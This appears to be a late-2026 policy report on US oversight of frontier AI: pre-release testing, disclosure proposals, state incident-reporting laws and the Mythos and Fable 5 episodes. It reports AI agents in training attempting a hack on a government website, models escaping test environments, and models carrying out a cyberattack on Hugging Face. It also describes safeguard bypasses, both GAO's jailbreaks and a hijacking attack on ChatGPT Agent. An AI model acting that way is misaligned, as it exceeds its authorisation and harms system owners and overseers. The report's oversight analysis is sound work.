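Warner made the most alarming claim about Mythos at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11. He said the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. The committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) page lists witnesses from a trade association, two think tanks and the AI Now research institute. None of them could confirm what the NSA had found.

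According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, Warner's remark in The Economist described a red-team exercise, in which an organisation simulates an attack on its own systems, and he made it while arguing for mandatory testing before release. There had been no outside intrusion, but social media users cited the quotation to claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said that it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions".

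A US official then gave the Associated Press a weaker version. On June 23, Finley (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together through Project Glasswing. The model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

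The official's version is safer to rely on because the official was describing the tests to a reporter, while Warner was repeating in a sentence what Rudd had told him. Finding a flaw in a classified system also doesn't amount to breaking in, since an attacker still has to reach the system and exploit the flaw. Neither account specifies what access the model started with. A model that begins with the source code or a user's login has a much easier task than one outside the network. Finley also doesn't specify which version of Mythos the agencies used, and by then Anthropic had a successor, Mythos 5.

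Some security specialists thought people were making too much of Mythos. More than 100 of them, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, wrote to the government that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good". They were asking the administration to lift its June restrictions on Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, so they had a reason to play down what set the models apart. Many also used competing models for security audits, which gave them some basis for comparison. If they were right, the NSA should have worried more about its systems, since other models might find the same flaws. IANS Research's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) recommended that organisations with old or custom-built systems isolate them and improve detection now, and plan the longer upgrades.

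Even on the weaker account, the tests gave the government information that no briefing could have. Anthropic could tell the NSA how Mythos performed on Linux or a web browser, but not what it would find in classified systems until someone tried it there.

### The 2024 plan for passing warnings on

Two years earlier, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024) had described a scenario much like this one, in which a developer discovers partway through training that its model has become far better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer reports this to a single government office, the coordinator, which passes the report to CISA. CISA verifies the finding and alerts the National Security Council. Agencies then work with the developer to find and patch flaws across several sectors. When an adversary builds a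 similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little.

The idea comes from cybersecurity, where researchers who find a software flaw commonly tell the vendor privately so it can prepare a fix before the flaw becomes public. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to do the same for dangerous capabilities, with "finders" who discover them, a coordinator who sorts the reports, and "defenders" who can act. They developed the plan through interviews with 66 experts. By late 2026, several of its parts existed in some form.

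| Part of the proposal | What it would involve | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finders | Developers, outside evaluators and government testers look for dangerous capabilities | Exists; developers, CAISI and the NSA all test models |
| Duty to report | Congress requires developers to report what they find | The narrower federal duty of 2024 ended in 2025 |
| Coordinator | One office receives reports and sends them to agencies that can act | CAISI is industry's main contact, but no agency publicly holds the whole job |
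| Lead agencies | One agency leads the response to each kind of risk | Partial; the NSA, CISA and the Treasury share work on a cyber benchmark |
| Government testing | Congress pays for agencies to run or check evaluations | Exists, with a small budget and by agreement with developers |
| Common scale | Agreed terms and thresholds show when to escalate a report | Partial; there is a classified threshold for cyber capability |
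| Defensive use | Developers and agencies use the capability to fix weaknesses | Exists as Project Glasswing, which Anthropic runs |

The lack of a coordinator mattered most in April, when Anthropic told several agencies about Mythos Preview but none was responsible for making sure the warning reached everyone who needed it. CISA, the usual channel to infrastructure operators, didn't have the model. Responsibility was still unclear on August 4, when five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, asked the administration which agencies and officials evaluate model risk and decide on restrictions (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

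Anthropic's approach had advantages, though. The companies that own the code got the model directly and could start repairs without waiting for an agency to triage a report. A government that took two months to get the model to CISA might not have run Project Glasswing any faster. Publicity also left the coordinator with less to do, since California could write its bulletin from what Anthropic and others had published. But attackers read the same announcements. O'Brien and colleagues wanted defenders to act while few outsiders knew that the capability existed, and it was public by April 7.

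A private programme also leaves a company to decide whose software matters most. Anthropic seems to have recognised this problem, because in April it suggested that an independent body of companies and public agencies might eventually take over such work. In October it instead moved Glasswing's members into an expanded version of its own Cyber Verification Program, where security teams apply to Anthropic for one of three levels of access.

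O'Brien and colleagues estimated that a coordinating office of 15 people, handling between 100 and 1,000 reports, would cost about $8 million a year. That is a small sum, but it is close to CAISI's entire $10 million budget. They considered placing the office in BIS, the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), CISA or an Energy Department office. In a later memo, *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, three of them, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, chose BIS and recommended that Congress require reporting to it.

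BIS had already collected reports from developers under the 2023 executive order, so the choice made sense at the time. It has looked more awkward since June 2026, when the Commerce Department used the export controls that BIS administers against Anthropic. A company will hesitate to volunteer bad news to an office that can restrict its product. The 2024 proposal noted that companies might worry less about reporting to a body within NIST, which isn't a regulator. A legal duty to report would make a company's reluctance matter less, but the coordinator would still depend on developers to look hard for dangerous capabilities and describe them candidly.

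## How does a government test a model before release?

In the United States, CAISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with their developers. According to NIST, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that were still unreleased. An executive order of June 2, 2026 added a second route, centred on the NSA, for testing models with advanced cyber capabilities.

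### Testing by agreement

The process starts with a contract. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The government has not published the terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. Under the June order, such a contract might cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, the risk of a disloyal insider, intellectual property, limits on use, and nondisclosure.

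Developers have reason to insist on these terms. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warns that federal systems holding sensitive model details could attract attackers. Companies that take part may also face closer scrutiny of their models' design and training data. In return, they get expertise they may lack. OpenAI says that the American and British institutes bring knowledge of national security and of metrology, the science of measurement.

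The developer and CAISI then agree on how CAISI will access the model. The 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments. CAISI often tests models with weakened safeguards, which carries risk. OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had reached the public internet, beyond the boundaries the testers intended, during outside cyber evaluations with reduced safeguards, including one by the British institute.

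In a capability test, testers give the model tasks and measure how far it gets. To carry out a cyberattack, for example, an attacker usually has to find a bug, turn it into a building block for an attack, and then join several blocks into an exploit that works from start to finish. A model may manage the early steps but fail at the last. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model in June 2026, found bugs and building blocks in the browsers Chromium and Firefox but did not produce a complete exploit by itself, according to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI therefore placed it below "Critical", the top level on its risk scale.

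A poor score shows only that the model failed under the conditions of the test. OpenAI's safety testing report, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), gives results at several levels of reasoning effort because performance changes with how much the model reasons. An agency with little computing power could easily underrate a model.

Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get help that the developer meant to block, or to turn the product against its user. One of the few CAISI findings about an American product with published numbers concerns ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's tool for using websites and computers on a person's behalf. CAISI's testers examined the whole product and found two new security flaws. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections would block an attack, CyberScoop reported. The testers then combined the flaws with a known technique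 for hijacking AI systems. Together, these would have let an attacker control the computers that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

*OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a brainai-pro.pages.dev summary of OpenAI's own post, reports that the demonstration attack worked about half the time and that OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This is good evidence that outside testers can find flaws a company has missed, but weaker evidence of how developers usually respond, because OpenAI chose to publish a case it had handled quickly.

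CAISI's other published evaluations mostly concern Chinese open-weight models. In July 2026, for example, it assessed Kimi K3 jointly with UK AISI, which reported that the model trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

After testing an unreleased American model, CAISI reports the results to the developer. Officials elsewhere in government may also learn the results through the TRAINS Taskforce, in which CAISI convenes experts from several agencies. The public may learn nothing about the tests. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 has no section on CAISI's tests of the model.

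The developer then decides what to fix and whether to release. NIST describes the intended result as "voluntary product improvements".

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the classified benchmark and the threshold for covered frontier models. They only had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, so the government's main AI testers had a secondary role.

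The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. It is not entirely clear whether "determination" means setting the threshold or applying it to a particular model. Tech Policy Press interprets it as the final decision on each model. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stresses that the decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian regulator.

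A developer cannot opt out of this step, but it can probably delay the label until release by refusing early contact, because the NSA can hardly run its benchmark on an unreleased model that the developer hasn't provided. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that only handing over access was optional and that the NSA would label models using a benchmark developers "can't see or contest". He is right that the order contains no appeal, but it attaches no penalty to the label.

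The NSA has good reason to keep the benchmark secret. If the agency published it, attackers would learn which skills worry the agency most, and a developer could tune a model to score just below the threshold. But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking the test.

The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release "to other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

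The 30-day period for government access comes before a model's release to trusted partners, which may be weeks before its public release. Many reports get this wrong, including Fortune (2026), which described the period as coming before "broader release". The order sets no length for the partner stage, so government access could begin well over 30 days before public release. It also sets no minimum for government access, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the terms.

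A draft that the White House shelved in May allowed 90 days for review, which would have given testers time for slow work such as checking whether a model's suggestions work in a laboratory. But Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and had a successor by June, so a 90-day review could last longer than a model stays at the frontier. Even 30 days is much longer than the few days that outside testers have sometimes had.

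Models that find software flaws faster than people can repair them create a separate problem. To address it, the order gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and willing companies. The clearinghouse coordinates scanning so that organisations don't interfere with each other, confirms that flaws are real, and prioritises patches. It resembles the coordinating office that O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2024, but it handles software flaws rather than reports of what a new model can do. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service.

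The framework's section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This disclaimer does not ban such requirements, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws, including export controls.

### An imagined model, day by day

Suppose a developer is finishing a model called Heron that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The dates below are invented because the government has not published its timetable, but the steps follow the order and CAISI's existing practice.

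| Day | What happens | Could the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer asks whether Heron is likely to count as covered | Yes, it need not ask |
| 8 | The developer lets the NSA run its benchmark on Heron | Yes |
| 15 | The NSA's director designates Heron a covered frontier model | No |
| 20 | The two sides sign confidentiality terms, and agencies receive Heron | Yes; it could also withhold the version without safeguards |
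| 20–50 | Agencies test Heron's capabilities and safeguards | Yes; it could offer a shorter period |
| 42 | Testers report a jailbreak and suggest a fix | Yes, it could leave the flaw in place |
| 45 | The developer and the government choose trusted partners, such as banks and software firms | Yes; it could reject a name or choose partners alone |
| 50 | The partners receive Heron and start repairing their systems | Yes; it could delay or cancel |
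| 80 | The developer releases Heron to the public | The developer picks the date; the order gives no agency a veto |

A developer could refuse at every step without breaking any rule in the order, but it would still have to deal with a government that buys AI, controls exports and has just learned that the company is hiding something. But the Congressional Research Service says the framework leaves gaps if major developers decline to join, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to reveal the risks.

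### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through an improvised version of this process before the framework existed. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, including at White House meetings that its chief executive, Sam Altman, attended in early June. ONCD and OSTP then asked the company to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

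On June 26 OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies. Accounts differ on how much say the government had in choosing them. OpenAI said publicly that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. But Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also described the partners as government-approved. The memo is more reliable, since Altman had little reason to exaggerate the government's control to his own staff.

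OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It argued that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders. It described the limited preview as the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

CAISI carried out further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model. That night the company announced that it would do so on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official rejected the source's description: "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

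The official was right about the law, as far as the June order goes. OpenAI's behaviour is harder to reconcile with the second statement, because the company limited a launch that it wanted to make broadly and widened it after the government's tests. Earlier in June the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so OpenAI knew what could happen to a developer that fell out with the administration, and no one needed to threaten it.

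OpenAI's partners were already using GPT-5.6 while CAISI tested it. Under the executive order's framework, by contrast, the government can test a model first, which gives testers a chance to find a serious flaw before any outside customer has the model.

### The framework since August

On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework, but it did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not disclose who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

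There was no public list of the framework's members. Five large developers have testing agreements with CAISI, and OpenAI said in June that it was working with the administration on the new process. Neither fact shows that a company joined the framework, which is a separate arrangement.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported on September 9 that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models, and that open-source developers had largely missed out on a preview. The large companies had read the framework, so they could plan their releases around rules that smaller competitors had not seen. Staged release is also a practical problem for open-source developers, because they can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. The White House had still not published the framework on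 September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The argument for keeping the benchmark secret doesn't apply to the whole framework. An attacker would gain little from knowing how a developer applies, how long testing takes or how the two sides choose partners. Trump's order classifies the benchmarking process but does not require secrecy about these things.

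Tucker (2026) reported on August 5, in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, that lawmakers complained the administration's AI strategy was "ad-hoc". The GPT-5.6 release supports their complaint, because officials and OpenAI negotiated the customers and timing for that one model without published criteria. A settled framework could fix this, but Congress and the public need to see the procedure to know whether agencies follow it.

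### A test that needed no consent

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, took a much simpler approach. In spring 2026, its investigators covertly tested whether four publicly available chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) would help someone plan an attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, reports that all four did.

The investigators randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios, a homemade bomb or an attack on the electrical grid, and tested it once. Every chatbot produced a plan in less than 12 hours. The safeguards reacted in each case by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. They then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander, to check whether the plans were feasible, according to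 ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

GAO acknowledged that the information was not new. It saw the danger in how quickly the chatbots assembled it, taking hours for work that might otherwise take weeks or months. GAO ran the test once per chatbot, which is enough to prove that the safeguards can fail but not to show how often they fail or which company's are best. GAO did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan. The companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the test.

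GAO tested models that anyone could use, so it needed no contract, and no developer could decline or set conditions. Because the testing was covert, the companies also could not prepare for it. But the safeguards were on, so the investigators could not measure everything the underlying models could do. They also started after the models were on sale, and the public got the results about seven months later.

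## What must US developers report by law?

No federal statute in force requires a developer to tell the government that a model has a dangerous capability. The 2023 federal reporting duty lapsed in 2025, and the June 2026 testing framework is voluntary. At the state level, California has required reports of certain AI incidents since January 1, 2026, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027. But both laws mainly cover harm that a model has already done.

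### Federal rules written for other purposes

A few general federal disclosure duties might happen to cover a dangerous model. Companies with publicly traded shares must tell investors about material risks. Since 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has also required them to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. That rule concerns intrusions into the company's own systems, so it doesn't apply when a developer finds that its model is very good at breaking into other people's. The developer might have to mention the risk of liability in its annual report, but probably in general terms and months later.

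Defence contracts commonly require the contractor to report a cyber incident within 72 hours if it affects systems that hold sensitive defence information. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 also sets a 72-hour limit, which will apply once CISA's final rule takes effect. If a criminal used an AI model to attack a power company, that law would normally require the power company to report the attack, and the model's developer might not have to report anything.

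A government customer could use its contract to require a developer to report new capabilities. The developer would then owe those reports only to that customer, and only while the contract lasted.

### What California and New York require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed one version in December 2025 and the final version on March 27, 2026, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. Summaries of the RAISE Act written in 2025 may therefore describe terms that no longer apply.

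The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended New York text, share most of their definitions. They differ mainly in deadlines, penalties and the office in charge.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report incidents | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
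| Who has extra duties | Large developers, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | The same |
| Deadline for an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having facts to support a reasonable belief, that it occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | The same |
| Receiving office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
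| Models used inside the company | Large developers send summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose | The same, but the office must agree to any other schedule |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Both laws define a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

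- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

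A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition also requires that the model do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

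These thresholds are very high. For example, if a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident in either state, because nobody had died or been hurt. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large developers can be fined for failing to do so.

California developers file their reports through a portal run by the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), which issued a bulletin on Mythos Preview in April. The public can also report incidents there, according to Cal-CSIC's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. An incident report must give the date of the event, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use of a model. The state may pass reports to the federal government, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and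 security.

The reports are exempt from public records requests in both states. From 2027 California must publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed, and New York must do the same from 2028. Until California's first summary appears, outsiders can't tell how many incidents, if any, developers have reported.

SB 53 also provides whistleblower protections for employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. According to CalMatters (2025), which described the law before it took effect, these employees can go to California's attorney general or a federal authority with reasonable evidence that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They do not have to wait for an incident, so they may warn the government about a capability that the company itself has no duty to report.

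The RAISE Act has no such whistleblower provisions, but it gives the state more information, funding and authority in other ways. Large developers must file a statement naming their main owners and contacts, and must pay for the new office. The office can also write further reporting rules. That power takes effect with the rest of the law in January 2027, as does the codified reporting section in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

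Illinois has also adopted a framework similar to SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank.

### Reporting an incident and reporting a capability

A rule that requires developers to report incidents may not cover a dangerous capability, as Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic withheld the model from general release, but there was no public report that it had killed or injured anyone, so the company probably had no critical safety incident to report to California. Unauthorised users reached the model through a vendor's systems, but that probably wasn't a critical safety incident either, since nobody reported that they had caused an injury.

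SB 53 did place other duties on a company in Anthropic's position. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities and decides whether a model is safe enough to deploy. When it deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

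The developer can publish the transparency report on the day of deployment, which gives officials no time to prepare. It may also remove details to protect cybersecurity or national security. It must keep the full version for five years but doesn't have to send it to the state. Officials may therefore see only the same redacted report as the public, without the most sensitive findings.

Before deployment, the state gets only the summaries of risk from internal use. Suppose a developer sends its summary on January 1 and discovers in mid-January that a new model can break into power stations. On the usual schedule, its next summary is due in April. The law also calls for written updates "as appropriate", which might mean sooner, but sets no deadline for them. And the developer has to send only a summary of its assessment, which could be much less informative than the test results.

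The clause on deceptive models comes closest to covering a capability, because it doesn't require an injury. But it excludes behaviour in tests designed to bring out deception, so a developer that finds deception this way has nothing to report under this clause. If the developer finds it during ordinary use, it may have 15 days to report it.

This fits poorly with the purpose stated by the California Legislature, which wrote that timely incident reports would help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that threaten the public. Under most of the law's definitions of an incident, a capability will have emerged some time before it causes one.

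Lawmakers still have good reasons to base reporting duties on incidents, and the EU also requires reports of serious incidents. A company can usually establish that someone was hurt, but whether a model has become dangerous is a matter of judgement, and the answer depends on how thoroughly the company tests it. A duty to report every worrying result could also give developers a reason to run fewer tests or describe the results cautiously.

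The lapsed federal duty largely avoided this problem because it covered red-team results whether or not the developer thought its model was dangerous. A state could copy that approach, but it would need people who could understand the results and keep them secure.

New York may be able to move in that direction without a new law. Its office can consider additional reporting requirements that support safety and transparency, and the act's list of examples is not exhaustive. A developer might argue that a rule on capabilities went beyond what the legislature intended, and the office has not yet had a chance to test whether such a rule would hold up.

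Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend California's law as a way of gathering evidence. Companies know the most about their models, so the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires disclosures that government bodies can check. The Carnegie report still lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents as unfinished work. Its contributors have since taken jobs on several sides of the issue, including at Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services. The argument for the law as a way of gathering evidence works only if the government receives the disclosures, but the definition of an incident excludes most of the events that would provide early evidence.

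### OpenAI's agents and government websites

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser) had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. Huamani and Burke (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the agents had accessed public information on two SEC websites and data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI said it had found no use of SEC credentials, no access to nonpublic information and no changes to the SEC's systems.

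Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported a more serious incident in which agents apparently from OpenAI attempted a simple hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department said its reviews found no sign of any effect on its website or databases. Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at state websites in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York. It could not clearly attribute all of this to OpenAI, which said it was reviewing the findings.

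Sam Altman said OpenAI was reviewing how its agents had used the internet during training and evaluation. *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon, 2026) also says the activity happened during testing. "Infiltrated" is too strong for what OpenAI and Transluce reported, since most of the activity OpenAI had reviewed was agents reading public pages, and the one attempted hack failed. But an attempted hack by a model in training is a bad sign, because the company presumably did not ask for it.

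It is not clear when the agencies learned of this. OpenAI said it was notifying organisations when it identified a possible effect on their systems, but Huamani and Burke give no dates for those notices and do not report whether any state office received one. OpenAI itself learned some of the information from Transluce, which had found data on the open web. The government had at least had a general warning. *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials said in August that autonomous agents might unintentionally intrude on government systems.

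Probably no law on AI incidents required OpenAI to report these events. The company is a large frontier developer under SB 53, but nothing in the public accounts fits the law's definition of a critical safety incident:

- Nobody is known to have stolen or altered a model's weights.
- The agents caused no known death or injury, even if OpenAI had lost control of them.
- The known effects were nowhere near the threshold for a catastrophe.
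- Neither OpenAI nor Transluce is reported to have found that the agents deceived OpenAI to escape its monitoring.

If OpenAI's review found deception of that kind outside a test designed to elicit it, and the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, SB 53 would give the company 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. The law would not require OpenAI to tell the SEC or the Education Department, because incident reports go to the state, not to the owner of the affected website.

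OpenAI might also have had to cover the behaviour in its periodic summary of risks from internal use. But SB 53 doesn't define internal use, and a company could argue that training and evaluating a model don't count. Even if they do, the duty covers assessments of catastrophic risk, which could reasonably leave out a failed attack on one website.

The RAISE Act was not yet in force. It would probably have made no difference, since it uses the same definition of an incident and mainly shortens the deadline.

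OpenAI's worst known case shows the same weakness. In July the company disclosed that two of its models were responsible for a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI company. Altman said in September that this was still the most severe event OpenAI had seen. SB 53 lists autonomous cyberattacks, but this one caused no death, injury or enormous damage. OpenAI therefore probably had no duty to report it unless the models had also deceived the company in the way the law describes.

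### California's proposed changes

California began to strengthen its rules in September, but it has not yet changed the definition of an incident. On September 9 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Neither law adds a duty to report dangerous capabilities. On September 18 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations, two years after he vetoed a tougher bill, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

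The resulting recommendations, published on November 18, propose wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing throughout a model's development, and power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) justified them partly by citing dozens of recent cases in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms. The present incident rule would cover few of those cases if nobody was hurt. Independent testing could close more of this gap than wider reporting, because testers can find a capability before a model uses it.

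These are recommendations, so developers don't have to follow them. SB 53 requires a smaller review. By January 1, 2027, the California Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered. The department invites public comments on those definitions on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The review does not have to consider what counts as an incident.

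### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

The Trump administration wants one national AI policy instead of different rules in each state. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order against state AI regulation that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act days later, as the National Law Review noted.

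An executive order can't repeal a state law. Only an act of Congress, or a regulation that Congress has authorised, can override (pre-empt) state law, and courts decide whether a federal and a state law conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has contested every federal move towards pre-emption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC also argues that no agency can erase state AI laws. That is harder to defend as a general principle, since Congress can give an agency such power, but the agency would have to show that Congress had done so.

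The most ambitious attempt in Congress came on June 4, 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The override would probably cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since both regulate frontier model developers.

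In return, the draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Whether the exchange is worthwhile would depend on what auditors could examine and who would receive their findings. A thorough audit twice a year might reveal a dangerous capability that neither state's incident rule covers. But if the state duties ended before the audits were working, the government would temporarily receive less information than it does now.

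Companies have a fair complaint about having to follow several sets of rules. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditing laws for this reason, Xinhua reported, while OpenAI supported them and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. The states' rules on incident reports differ less than the complaint suggests, because a developer could meet both California's and New York's deadlines by using New York's 72-hour limit everywhere.

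As of early December 2026, Congress had not overridden either law. Democrats are due to control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the differences between states to continue but think the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

A federal reporting rule could spare companies duplicate work without overriding state law. Both state laws let the responsible office accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. New York would still require companies to send it a copy of each report at the same time as they send it to the federal government.

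## Why did the US order access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off?

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials had heard of a jailbreak in Fable 5 and feared that foreign military intelligence services might gain access to the models' hacking capabilities. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce used export controls, which Congress wrote for goods and technology that leave the country; no AI law gave it this power. It withdrew the controls on the models 18 days later.

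### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards meant to block hacking help, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities at once.

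Anthropic notified the government several times before the release and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself says the government explicitly approved the launch. No law required approval. An administration official complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Both accounts may be right, since Anthropic said openly at the launch that some jailbreaks were inevitable, and the officials who had discussed the release presumably knew that too.

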